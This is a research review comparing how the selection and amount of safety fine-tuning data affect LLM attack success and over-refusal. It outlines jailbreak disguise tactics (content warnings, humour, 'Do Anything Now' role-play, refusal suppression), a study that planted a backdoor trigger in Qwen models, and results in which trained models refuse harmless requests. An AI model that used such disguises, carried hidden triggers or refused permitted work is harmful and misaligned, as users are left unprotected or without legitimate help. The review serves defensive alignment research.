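*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) cites Bianchi and colleagues for the claim that more than 2,000 safety examples increase over-refusal, although their experiments used no more than 2,000. It introduces Less is Safer, a dataset of 2,400 examples, some of which are meant to counter over-refusal. The researchers select examples using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states down into more interpretable features. The selection is guided by features that are active more often on safety data than on general text. Fine-tuning on the set takes about one GPU-hour, compared with 289 for WildJailbreak. The difference matters little to a large company, but more to someone with a single GPU, who would need twelve days to train on WildJailbreak.

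### How STAR-1 went from 529,816 prompts to 1,000

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, tested a strict filter on safety data itself. They used five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had trained them on the output of its larger R1 model.

The filtering started with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 public sources, including WildJailbreak and PKU-SafeRLHF. Three rounds of deduplication removed prompts that shared runs of words, had similar vocabulary or had nearly the same meaning, along with prompts that resembled the test questions. This left 40,961 instructions.

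GPT-4o assigned each prompt to one or more of eight categories of harm, and the researchers wrote a policy for each category. They gave R1 the prompt with the relevant policy and asked it to reason about which rules applied before answering. In one example, a user wants to find out where witnesses live in order to threaten them. R1's reasoning cites the harassment policy, and its answer is a short refusal. The training example omits the policy text from the prompt, so the model being trained has to learn to recall it.

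GPT-4o then scored every example from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

- safety compliance, meaning that both the reasoning and the answer are helpful, honest and harmless
- policy relevancy, meaning that the reasoning applies the right rules and no others
- reasoning accuracy, meaning that the reasoning is logical and agrees with the answer.

Only 2,368 examples, fewer than 6%, scored 10 on all three. Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000 by removing examples from overrepresented groups one at a time. For each example, they multiplied its source's share of the remaining set by its category's share, provided that both shares were at least average. An example from a source that supplies 30% of the set, in a category that makes up 20%, gets 0.06 and is removed before an example with 0.03. This step protects small categories from the thinning that Sorscher and colleagues saw when they applied a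 single cut-off to ImageNet. But because it starts from the perfect scorers, it can't restore kinds of requests that R1 rarely answered perfectly.

Training took five passes through the data, or 40 weight updates. Wang and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard classifier to measure the share of safe responses on four sets of harmful prompts: StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak, the 100 misuse requests of JailbreakBench, and WildChat, which consists of real conversations with toxic content. The average share rose from 35.8% to 90.3% for the smallest model and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the largest. Across all five models, the share of safe responses rose by an average of 40 percentage points, while the average score on five reasoning tests fell by 1.1 points. The 7-billion-parameter model had the largest reasoning loss, at 3 points, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained slightly.

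### What the STAR-1 comparisons isolate

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how much of this came from the filter. They put together a second set of 1,000 examples from the same 40,961, with an average score of 7.7. They also trained on SafeChain, an older dataset of 40,000 examples. *SafeChain* (2025) had introduced it to make reasoning models safer without spoiling their reasoning, and had found that it did better than existing datasets on the same two small models. The results, in per cent, were:

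| Training set | Safety, 1.5B | Safety, 7B | Reasoning, 1.5B | Reasoning, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 45.4 | 44.2 | 60.4 |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1 | 67.1 | 41.3 | 60.6 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 40.0 | 59.7 |
| STAR-1, medium scores, 1,000 | 76.0 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 57.7 |
| STAR-1, high scores, 1,000 | 90.3 | 93.3 | 43.0 | 57.4 |

The comparison between the high-scoring and medium-scoring sets comes closest to isolating the filter's effect. Both sets have 1,000 examples from the same pool, and R1 wrote all the responses under the same policies. The high-scoring set was ahead by 14.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 9.4 at 7 billion, which are large differences for a change only in which examples were selected.

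Even so, the medium set is a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues chose it for its lower scores rather than at random, and a random thousand examples might have done better or worse. Under GPT-4o's scoring guide, a response that scores 6 or 7 for safety compliance has minor harmful elements. Some of the medium examples may therefore have taught the wrong behaviour, and the gap may come largely from removing errors. The balancing by source and category, which Wang and colleagues describe only for the high-scoring set, could also have contributed.

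The comparison with SafeChain changes much more than the filter. Training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples made the smaller model 19 points safer than training on all of SafeChain did, and the larger model 22.7 points safer. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that quality can matter more than quantity. But the two datasets have different prompts, and SafeChain's reasoning doesn't cite explicit policies. Training on even the medium-scoring examples worked better than training on all of SafeChain, which suggests that the way R1 wrote the responses explains much of the lead. SafeChain also mixes harmful and benign prompts, while STAR-1 has only harmful ones, so a random 1,000 examples from SafeChain contain fewer requests that the model should refuse.

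The comparison within SafeChain is a much cleaner test of volume, and there more data helped a little. Going from 1,000 random examples to all 40,000 raised safety by 5.2 points on the smaller model and 3.5 on the larger one. Most of the smaller model's gain came from JailbreakBench, where the share of safe responses rose from 43% to 63%. That share fell slightly on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. These gains are small for forty times as much data, but they don't support the idea that volume is harmful in itself.

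How much volume helps may also depend on the training method. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models on 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of SafeChain, keeping the mix of harmful and benign prompts constant. Its method trains the model on replies the model generates itself, and the results changed little with the size of the set. This supports using a small set, though the researchers subsampled SafeChain and did not look for its best examples.

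Wang and colleagues report no run on all 40,961 of their examples or on a random 1,000 of them. Their heading for this part of the work refers to "less is more", but they never compared a smaller set with a larger one from the same data. The full set would have added the 1,368 perfect examples they removed only for balance, and about 38,600 others of mixed quality. Many of those others were flawed, which might have lowered the result to the level of the medium set.

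Whether the responses included reasoning had an even larger effect than the filter. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from STAR-1, safety fell by 36.2 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 14.1 on the 7-billion one. The effect was reversed on ordinary chat models, which answer without a chain of thought. Llama-3.1-8B reached 97.7% with the answers alone and 91.4% with the reasoning included. A set strictly filtered for one type of model may therefore not be the best set for another.

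STAR-1 also made the models refuse too many harmless requests. To counter this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 1,000 harmful requests as a similar but harmless one. "How to break into a house?", for instance, became a question about a locked Excel spreadsheet. R1 answered these requests, and a second filter kept 915 examples in which R1 had helped fully and reasoned well. Adding them nearly doubled the size of the training set. Two models then answered 78.1% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 68.9%, with partial refusals counted as half an answer, but average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

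### Cliff-as-a-Judge

STAR-1's filter scores the text of each example without considering the model that will be trained on it. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) instead selects examples by how the model itself handles them. Yin and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reasoning model's hidden state at any point in its chain of thought and estimates the probability that it will refuse. When many poorly aligned models are given a harmful prompt, this probability rises at first, stays high for most of the reasoning, then drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. The paper calls this drop the refusal cliff.

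The cliff is some of the best evidence that these models detect harmful requests but fail to refuse them. Yin and colleagues traced it to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10% without any new training examples.

The Cliff-as-a-Judge selection method measures how hard an example is by the height of its cliff. This height, called the misalignment score, is the refusal score on the plateau minus the refusal score at the end. If a prompt's refusal score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, its misalignment score is 0.7, and the developer keeps it. A prompt that falls from 0.9 to 0.85 gets only 0.05. The model already refuses it, so the developer can safely leave it out.

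A disguised request may never raise the refusal score. If the score stays at 0.1 throughout, the misalignment score is zero, and the developer discards the request along with the prompts that the model already handles. The method therefore finds requests that the model recognises as harmful but answers anyway, and misses the unrecognised ones, from which the model arguably has the most to learn.

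Yin and colleagues started from 40,000 WildJailbreak examples and kept the 700 with the highest scores. For comparison, they trained on the full set, on about 21,600 examples chosen by keyword rules, and on about 5,600 chosen by Llama Guard. They tested on JailbreakBench, which makes plain harmful requests, and on disguised requests from WildJailbreak. The attack success rates for two R1-distilled models, in per cent, were:

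| Training set | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Keyword rules, 21,600 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard, 5,600 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Cliff-as-a-Judge, 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Yin and colleagues describe the safety of the smallest set as "comparable" to that of the full one. Averaged over the four columns, the attack success rate starts at about 30% and falls to 5.0% with 700 examples and to 1.6% with 40,000. The word is fair as a description of the improvement, since less than 2% of the data achieved 88% of the full set's reduction in attack success. But three times as many attacks still succeed with the smallest set, so the word is too generous for someone defending a deployed model. Any single difference of two or three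 points could be chance, but the 700 examples did worse than the full set in all four columns. The average also rises with each reduction in size, from 1.6% to 2.8%, 3.5% and 5.0%.

The gap is about twice as wide on the disguised requests as on the plain ones, as would be expected if the score misses requests that the model fails to recognise. But the full set also contains far more WildJailbreak examples, so the models trained on it were trained on more examples of that style of disguise.

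The models trained on the smaller set were less safe but kept slightly more of their reasoning ability. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, training on the full set lowered the two models' scores by 2.0 and 2.5 points, while training on the 700 examples lowered them by 1.0 and 0.7. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the smaller set was ahead by 0.1 and 1.3 points. Its average advantage over both tests was about one point, but its attack success rate was 3.4 points higher. Yin and colleagues did not report over-refusal, where earlier work suggests a smaller set might have its clearest advantage.

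Even the one-point advantage may have little to do with choosing the right examples. According to the published settings, training made a single pass through the data in batches of four, which means 175 weight updates for the small set and 10,000 for the full one. A model usually forgets less when its weights change less. Having fewer updates may also have hurt the small set's safety results, and a second or third pass might have closed part of the gap. Yin and colleagues also did not train on 700 randomly chosen examples, which could have done well, since Bianchi and colleagues substantially reduced harmfulness with 500 to 1,000 unfiltered examples.

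## The case for keeping the volume

A developer who worries mainly about attacks could take Yin and colleagues' results as an argument for keeping all 40,000 examples, since on average more attacks succeeded with each smaller set. Supporters of large safety sets expect this because they think harmful requests and the disguises for them are numerous and individually rare, so a small set leaves gaps that attackers look for. They also object that a filter makes most of its mistakes on unusual examples, which are the ones that fill the gaps, and that running it can cost more than training on everything.

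### Rare disguises, filter mistakes and cost

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), which introduced the WildJailbreak dataset, gives an idea of how many disguises exist. The researchers collected 16,854 harmful prompts that ordinary users had sent to chatbots and had GPT-4 list the tactics in each. After merging near-duplicates, they had 5,688 distinct tactics, such as putting a content warning before the harmful text or passing the harm off as humour. The average prompt combined about six tactics. In samples of 500 prompts each from HH-RLHF and the safety data of Bianchi and colleagues, the average was below two in both.

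Suppose a developer disguises each request with two to seven tactics, chosen at random from this list, with each equally likely. A set of 1,000 requests would use about 4,500 tactics, counting repeats, and cover about 55% of the list. A set of 10,000 would cover practically all of it. Real tactics are not equally common, so covering the rarest would take an even larger set.

The same arithmetic limits the coverage argument. Attackers combine tactics, and 5,688 tactics make about 16 million pairs. By the same assumptions, the 82,728 disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak contain about 770,000 pairs, less than 5% of the total even if no pair repeats. A model therefore has to generalise from the combinations in its training data, however large the set. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that the data needed for a given level of generalisation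 can grow exponentially with the size of the input space.

A filter's mistakes are easy to overlook when they affect rare examples. If 100 of 10,000 examples are unusual, and a filter wrongly discards 60% of those and 5% of the rest, a spot check would find an error rate below 6%. That sounds acceptable, but the set has lost more than half of its unusual examples. The WildJailbreak researchers had a similar problem when they used OpenAI's moderation tool to find harmful conversations. The tool sometimes missed subtle prompts, so they also kept conversations in which it had flagged only the chatbot's reply.

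*Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that a model pretrained on only the safest-rated text had a higher attack success rate than one pretrained on the whole collection, probably because the safest-rated text contained too few unsafe patterns. This result comes from pretraining, so it applies to fine-tuning only by analogy.

Scoring every example with a judge model can take more computation than training on the full set. Training on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it with a model of the same size. If a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model for two passes, scoring therefore takes more computation than training once the judge exceeds 42 billion parameters, even before it writes out a verdict. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs and decided that annotating all of them could be prohibitively expensive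 even with language models. This objection to filtering is weaker for a public dataset, because one team can score it and everyone else can train on the smaller set.

### What each part of WildJailbreak contributes

WildJailbreak has about 262,000 examples of four kinds. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories, and 50,050 plain harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to avoid bacteria when preparing raw sushi. Language models then used the collected tactics to rewrite requests from both groups, which gave 82,728 adversarial harmful requests and 78,706 adversarial harmless ones. GPT-3.5 wrote refusals for the harmful requests and ordinary answers for the harmless ones.

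The best-known evidence for keeping the volume comes from a dataset that had already been filtered for relevance. Two automatic filters had removed adversarial harmful requests that had gone off topic or no longer posed much risk.

The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 300,000 general instructions and 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, with 50,000 of each of the four WildJailbreak kinds. They then repeated the training without some of those kinds. They measured the attack success rate on plain requests from HarmBench, on "Do Anything Now" prompts (human-written role-play jailbreaks), and on new disguised requests from WildJailbreak. The last column gives the share of disguised but harmless requests that the model refused. All figures are in per cent.

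| Safety data added | ASR, plain | ASR, Do Anything Now | ASR, disguised | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 2.0 |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 |
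| Older public safety sets | 66.0 | 27.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 |

Training only on plain harmful requests left more than half of the adversarial ones working, and training only on adversarial requests left a fifth of the plain ones working, so neither kind of example replaced the other. This is good evidence for covering both kinds, though it concerns the mix of examples more than their number.

The harmless examples prevented over-refusal and also made the model more resistant to harmful prompts. When the researchers removed them from the adversarial data, the success rate of the Do Anything Now prompts rose from 16.0% to 44.3%, and that of plain harmful requests from 20.8% to 32.1%. A relevance filter that kept only harmful requests would have discarded these examples. They may have helped the model learn what makes a request harmful, or they may have helped simply by making the dataset larger.

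The researchers call all four kinds of data indispensable, but every reduced run dropped at least two kinds, so none shows the effect of removing just one. The case for keeping plain harmless requests is the weakest. When the training set held only plain requests, including the harmless ones lowered refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 10.4% to 6.4%, but a model trained only on adversarial data, without any plain harmless requests, refused 6.8%.

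The last row of the table is evidence against keeping everything. The older public sets included a collection of Do Anything Now prompts, HH-RLHF and an earlier safety set from Peking University. Adding them made the model more likely to comply with plain harmful requests than adding no safety data. The researchers suspect that supervised fine-tuning taught the model to copy "chosen" replies that were only better than the rejected ones. The clearest gain was against Do Anything Now attacks, which the training data covered.

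A crude filter also made the model less safe in the same project. The researchers noticed that a few of the refusals in the general instructions began by refusing and then complied. They deleted every reply that contained refusal keywords, which removed the sound refusals along with the contradictory ones. The share of plain harmful requests that succeeded rose from 20.8% to 59.1%.

### From 2,000 to 60,000 examples

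To study volume, the WildJailbreak researchers mixed growing amounts of their safety data with 150,000 general instructions. They scored each model by averaging the share of harmful requests it resisted and the share of harmless requests it answered. As few as 2,000 safety examples improved the score significantly, but raising it above 95% took far more data, both plain and adversarial, up to 60,000 examples.

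This is consistent with the results of Bianchi and colleagues, who got large gains from no more than 1,000 examples. They tested malicious instructions without elaborate disguises, and their models still gave some harmful answers. Together, the two studies suggest that the first thousand examples teach a model to refuse obviously harmful requests and that the rest are needed mainly for reliability and for disguised attacks.

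The experiment does not isolate volume, though, because the proportion of safety data also rose, from 1.3% of the training mixture at 2,000 examples to 29% at 60,000. The researchers also did not train on a filtered set of 10,000 drawn from the 60,000, so they could not tell whether such a set would have exceeded 95% too.

Meta had run a similar test in 2023 while building Llama 2-Chat. It trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, then scored each version's replies to test prompts.

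The average safety score rose with the amount of safety data, and the worst replies, which matter most to supporters of volume, gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, which Meta attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data. False refusals became more common. With all the safety data, they affected only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but the rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

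Meta's safety scores came from its own reward model, trained on its annotators' safety judgements. A rising score therefore partly means that the chatbot had learned to write replies that the reward model scored highly. Human testers provided a more independent check. At first, they found 1.8 prompts per person per hour that made the 7-billion-parameter model produce a violating reply. After several rounds of testing and retraining, the rate fell to 0.45. Meta took training data from these sessions, so at least part of the improvement came from examples aimed at known weaknesses, which is a different policy from keeping every example in a pool.

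Neither Meta nor the WildJailbreak researchers compared a large set with a filtered set of equal size. Both added strong and weak examples together. Their results give a developer with 2,000 examples good reason to collect more of the same quality, but do not show that the weakest examples contributed anything.

Longer training may also explain the gains from larger datasets. Guan and colleagues found that DPO improved steadily as they added unfiltered pairs, but they caution that the larger sets also received more optimisation steps. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) offers some evidence that, at least in image generation, a larger and more varied training set can help even with less training. The study's defence against unsafe images improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 5,000 and then 10,000 examples. It approached its best performance after 25,000 training iterations with the largest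 set, compared with 50,000 with the smallest.

### Forty million preference pairs

Liu and colleagues ran the largest test of volume against quality, training reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their preference pairs cover much more than safety, and a reward model only judges replies. Still, the experiment separates curated from uncurated volume at a scale that safety researchers have not matched.

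In a test on an early version of the collection, with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data did not improve the reward model. Adding curated pairs instead greatly improved performance, which kept rising as more were added and rose most in the stage that added the largest number.

Their curation targeted wrong labels and kept easy pairs, which the hardness filters described earlier discard. If the current best reward model's preference matched a pair's label, they kept the pair without further checks. If it didn't, they used a group of language models to judge the pair, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples. They also used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, to find labels worth keeping. They kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

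Liu and colleagues then swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the 14 million discarded pairs and added these pairs to the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, and its accuracy at picking the most harmless of several replies rose from 82.8% to 86.6%. Many of the discarded pairs were therefore useful once relabelled. For a safety set, this favours repairing mislabelled examples over deleting them, provided the new "chosen" reply is itself safe.

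The gains from filtering depended on the quality of the checking. In a smaller experiment on the first round of curation, filtering with language models alone raised the average score by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. In another comparison, people who saw only the conversation and the two replies added 0.4 points, while people who also had annotation guidelines, search engines and other tools added 3.2. Supporters of volume can fairly argue that an automatic filter may barely improve the score, but adding unchecked pairs barely improved it either.

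### What recent open models keep

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI and their training data. The 7-billion-parameter Think model, which reasons before it answers, trained on 89,642 safety prompts, nearly half of them from WildJailbreak. These made up about 4% of its supervised data. Filters for broken formatting, mentions of other developers' models, repetition and Chinese text had removed only about 1% of the safety prompts. The institute thus chose to keep the volume rather than filter the prompts for relevance to safety.

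The results do not show that this volume was enough. After supervised training, the Think model refused 23.4% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests. The Instruct model of the same size, which answers without a reasoning trace, trained on 110,295 safety prompts and refused 80.9%. The small difference in volume is unlikely to explain the gap. The Instruct model started from the Think model's weights, so it had trained on both sets. In addition, DeepSeek's R1 wrote the replies the Think model trained on, and none of the listed filters checked whether R1 had declined a harmful request. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 refused only 4.5% of the same test prompts, so some of R1's replies may well have taught the Think model to comply.

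A later change had a larger effect without any new safety dataset. The institute extended the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter Think model, using mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat problems. Refusals of the disguised harmful requests rose from 25.6% to 71.7%. The model also answered fewer of the disguised harmless requests, down from 99.7% to 92.3%.

The institute trained mixtures with and without safety data but scored them only on general abilities. Adding safety examples to one supervised mixture lowered its average score from 29.0 to 27.0, and removing safety pairs from a preference mixture lowered its average from 54.3 to 51.0. More than half of each net change came from a single coding test. These runs help a developer predict side effects, but they don't measure how safety depends on the volume of safety data.

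For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA paired unsafe prompts with instructions for a suitable refusal, such as directing someone at risk of self-harm to a helpline, then filtered the replies with a content-safety classifier. This kind of filter removes examples that teach the wrong behaviour, regardless of how common or difficult the prompt is. It removes mislabelled examples, which do the most damage, with less risk of reducing coverage.

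### Early plateaus and the missing scaling law

Several recent experiments suggest that the benefits of more data end sooner than the WildJailbreak curve implies. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studied models that send each word fragment through only some of their components. In most settings, training on a quarter to a half of the jailbreak examples gave about the same safety as training on all of them, though results fluctuated more against stronger attacks such as persuasion. The smaller sets were already well targeted, because every example was a jailbreak that had worked.

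A plateau in refusals can also be misleading. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models on refusals alone. Their refusal of harmful prompts levelled off within a few steps, but their refusal of harmless prompts kept climbing, passing 80% in three models by the tenth step and in the other two by the thirtieth. The models were learning to refuse everything, so the early plateau did not mean that a handful of examples was enough.

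Too much safety data can make a model less safe. *GR-SAP* (2026) mixed generated safety examples into later fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, to keep the models from losing their existing safety. A mixing ratio of 0.1 generally worked best. When the ratio approached 0.3 during training on school mathematics, Llama 3's harmfulness score on WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. The paper suggests that the additional data added noise and blurred the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. These models were already good at refusing harmful requests before the experiment, so the same ratio may not be best for a model learning to refuse for the first time.

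Nobody appears to have published a formula that predicts a chat model's attack success rate from the number of safety examples, though one would be useful given how varied these results are. The closest work, Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), instead estimates how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size. Canale reports finding no earlier paper that measures this directly. Canale reanalysed public data on classifiers from the Pythia family that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks. The computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the size of the model, so a model ten times as large would need about four times the computation. The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. The formula does not give the number or quality of examples required.

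Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor, but general safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. For this kind of hidden weakness, a few hundred examples that contain the trigger are more useful than a larger set that leaves it out.

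## Whether weak examples are wrong or only uninformative

If weak examples add nothing, a developer can keep them, since they only lengthen training. If they make the model less safe, good examples have to make up for them, and collecting more of the same mixture may never produce as safe a model as the good examples alone. For DPO, the experiments mostly suggest that weak examples make the model less safe. The harm seems to come less from reversed labels than from pairs in which both replies are unsafe or both are safe.

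### What a pair with two unsafe replies teaches

For each pair, DPO changes the model's weights in proportion to

β · w · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

Here ∇log π is the direction of change that raises a reply's log-probability fastest, and w is the weight described earlier. The expression involves only the two replies in the pair, so if neither is a refusal, the pair doesn't directly train the model to refuse or not to refuse. Training on it can still change how often the model refuses, because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one.

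Suppose a model responds to a request for a forged prescription by refusing 60% of the time, giving unsafe reply A 25% of the time and giving unsafe reply B 15% of the time. Each probability comes from a score, and one extra unit of score multiplies a reply's odds by about 2.7. Suppose also that training can change each score separately. Training on a pair with A chosen and B rejected raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount. If each of those scores changes by one unit, the model gives A 51% of the time and B 4%, and refusals fall to 45%. If the pair had the refusal chosen and A rejected, the same change would raise refusals to 87%.

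The effect depends on which unsafe reply was more common. If A starts at 10% and B at 30%, a change of one unit raises refusals from 60% to 61%, because it suppresses B, the more common unsafe reply. A change of two units lowers refusals to 43%, because A has by then become common. A pair like this can therefore help early in training and do harm later.

In a real model, all replies depend on the same weights, so training on two similar replies can also change the probability of others. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train small models on a single question with a one-word answer. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" became more likely. DPO requires only that the gap between the two replies grows, so both can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more.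 The model represents "No" and "Never" by similar vectors, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the meaning they share. The resulting vector can point towards an unrelated word or even the opposite one.

The same thing happened with refusals. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and had each model write two replies to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. They ranked refusals above other replies and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The refusal rate also fell when the models were trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals.

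Razin and colleagues prevented the damage by filtering. They scored how similar the two replies in each pair were in the model's hidden states and kept the most distinct 5%, which were mostly pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal. Refusal rates then rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. In this experiment, the weak pairs clearly made the model refuse less, even though most of them contained nothing harmful. The problem may be milder in public datasets, because replies from different sources are likely to differ more than two replies by the same model. Refusals did not drop when Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled replies from a varied group of models.

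### Two thousand pairs against forty thousand

Guan and colleagues measured how this plays out as a safety set grows. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on increasing numbers of pairs from the original PKU-SafeRLHF set of 63,094, and separately on pairs from its 5,406 contrastive ones. They then tested each model with the refusal-suppression attack, which succeeded 34.9% of the time before training. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

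| Pairs | Original set | Contrastive pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| 200 | 34.7 | 33.5 |
| 500 | 33.3 | 28.8 |
| 1,000 | 31.4 | 24.0 |
| 2,000 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| 5,000 (contrastive: 5,406) | 25.0 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 19.8 | |
| 20,000 | 16.3 | |
| 40,000 | 12.2 | |
| 63,094 | 9.9 | |

The row for 5,000 pairs best isolates the effect of filtering, because both models made two passes through almost the same number of pairs in batches of 256, and so received about 40 weight updates each. One in four attacks succeeded against the model trained on the original data, compared with about one in 300 against the model trained on contrastive pairs.

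The table also gives an exchange rate between filtered and unfiltered data. The 2,000 contrastive pairs did about as well as 40,000 from the original set, or roughly one for twenty. Interpolating between the rows gives slightly more exact values:

| Contrastive pairs | Original pairs with the same ASR | Original pairs per contrastive pair |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 1,400 | 3 |
| 1,000 | about 5,700 | 6 |
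| 2,000 | about 36,000 | 18 |
| 5,406 | more than 63,094 | more than 12 |

About one in 12 pairs in the original set is contrastive. If the other eleven neither helped nor harmed the model, a developer would need about 12 original pairs to replace one contrastive pair, whatever the size of the set. For small sets, the number needed is below 12, so the other pairs may have helped a little, although the extra weight updates could also explain it. At 2,000 contrastive pairs, the number is above 12, even though the matching original set gave the model about 18 times as many updates. We would expect this pattern if pairs with two unsafe replies help early and hurt later, but Guan and colleagues did not test that explanation.

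The full original set contains the 5,406 contrastive pairs and 57,688 others. Two passes through it show the model each contrastive pair as often as two passes through the filtered set. If the other pairs were only uninformative, the attack success rate should have been close to 0.3%. It was 9.9%, so they made the result worse. Overtraining is an unlikely explanation, because attack success was still falling as the original set grew. Different labels might account for part of the gap. The safe reply is always the chosen one in the filtered set, but the original set has its own preference labels, and any that favour the unsafe reply would teach the model to prefer it.

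The same table can also support keeping the volume, since removing the extra pairs helps only if a developer can identify them. A developer who can't tell which pairs are contrastive does better with all 63,094 than with any smaller sample of them.

Guan and colleagues also tested flow-based steering, which controls a model by shifting its hidden states while it writes, without changing its weights. Here the weak pairs did add nothing. The attack success rate was 27.4% with 200 contrastive pairs. With original pairs it was never below 30.1%, and with all 63,094 it was 35.3%, about the same as with no steering.

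Guan and colleagues repeated the comparison between the full set and the contrastive pairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a second attack and a measure of over-refusal (all in per cent):

| Training data | ASR, AIM | ASR, refusal suppression | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 29.7 | 10.8 |
| Original, 63,094 pairs | 2.9 | 12.5 | 9.2 |
| Contrastive, 5,406 pairs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 |

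The contrastive pairs stopped both attacks completely, and over-refusal was no higher than with the full set, so the safety gain on this model did not come from refusing everything. The result for the smaller Qwen model is less reassuring. Training on its contrastive pairs raised over-refusal from 47.6% to 69.2%, so some of the fall to 0.3% probably reflects a general tendency to refuse. The scaling runs measured only attack success, so they do not show whether the unfiltered sets also raised over-refusal.

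The exchange rate is also imprecise. Guan and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds only for 100 and 200 pairs, where the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points. An error of that size in the figure for 2,000 contrastive pairs could put the rate anywhere between 15 and 23. The true uncertainty may be larger, because a model has little chance to vary after about two weight updates. All the scaling results come from one small model, one fixed training recipe and one attack that does not adapt to the model's defences. These limits affect the exact rate much more than the contrast between 25.0% and 0.3%.

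### The PiKacHHU audit

Contrastive pairs are also scarce in the combined data that Kumar and colleagues audited in May 2026. They had GPT-4o-mini label every reply as safe or unsafe in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. They kept a pair only if its chosen reply was safe and its rejected reply unsafe. This left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (11.8%), which they released as PiKacHHU.

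For each source, they report how many chosen replies were unsafe, how many rejected replies were safe and how many pairs survived. From these figures one can work out how common each combination was, in per cent:

| Pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Both unsafe | 81.9 | 4.8 |
| Both safe | 1.8 | 85.4 |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3 | 1.8 |

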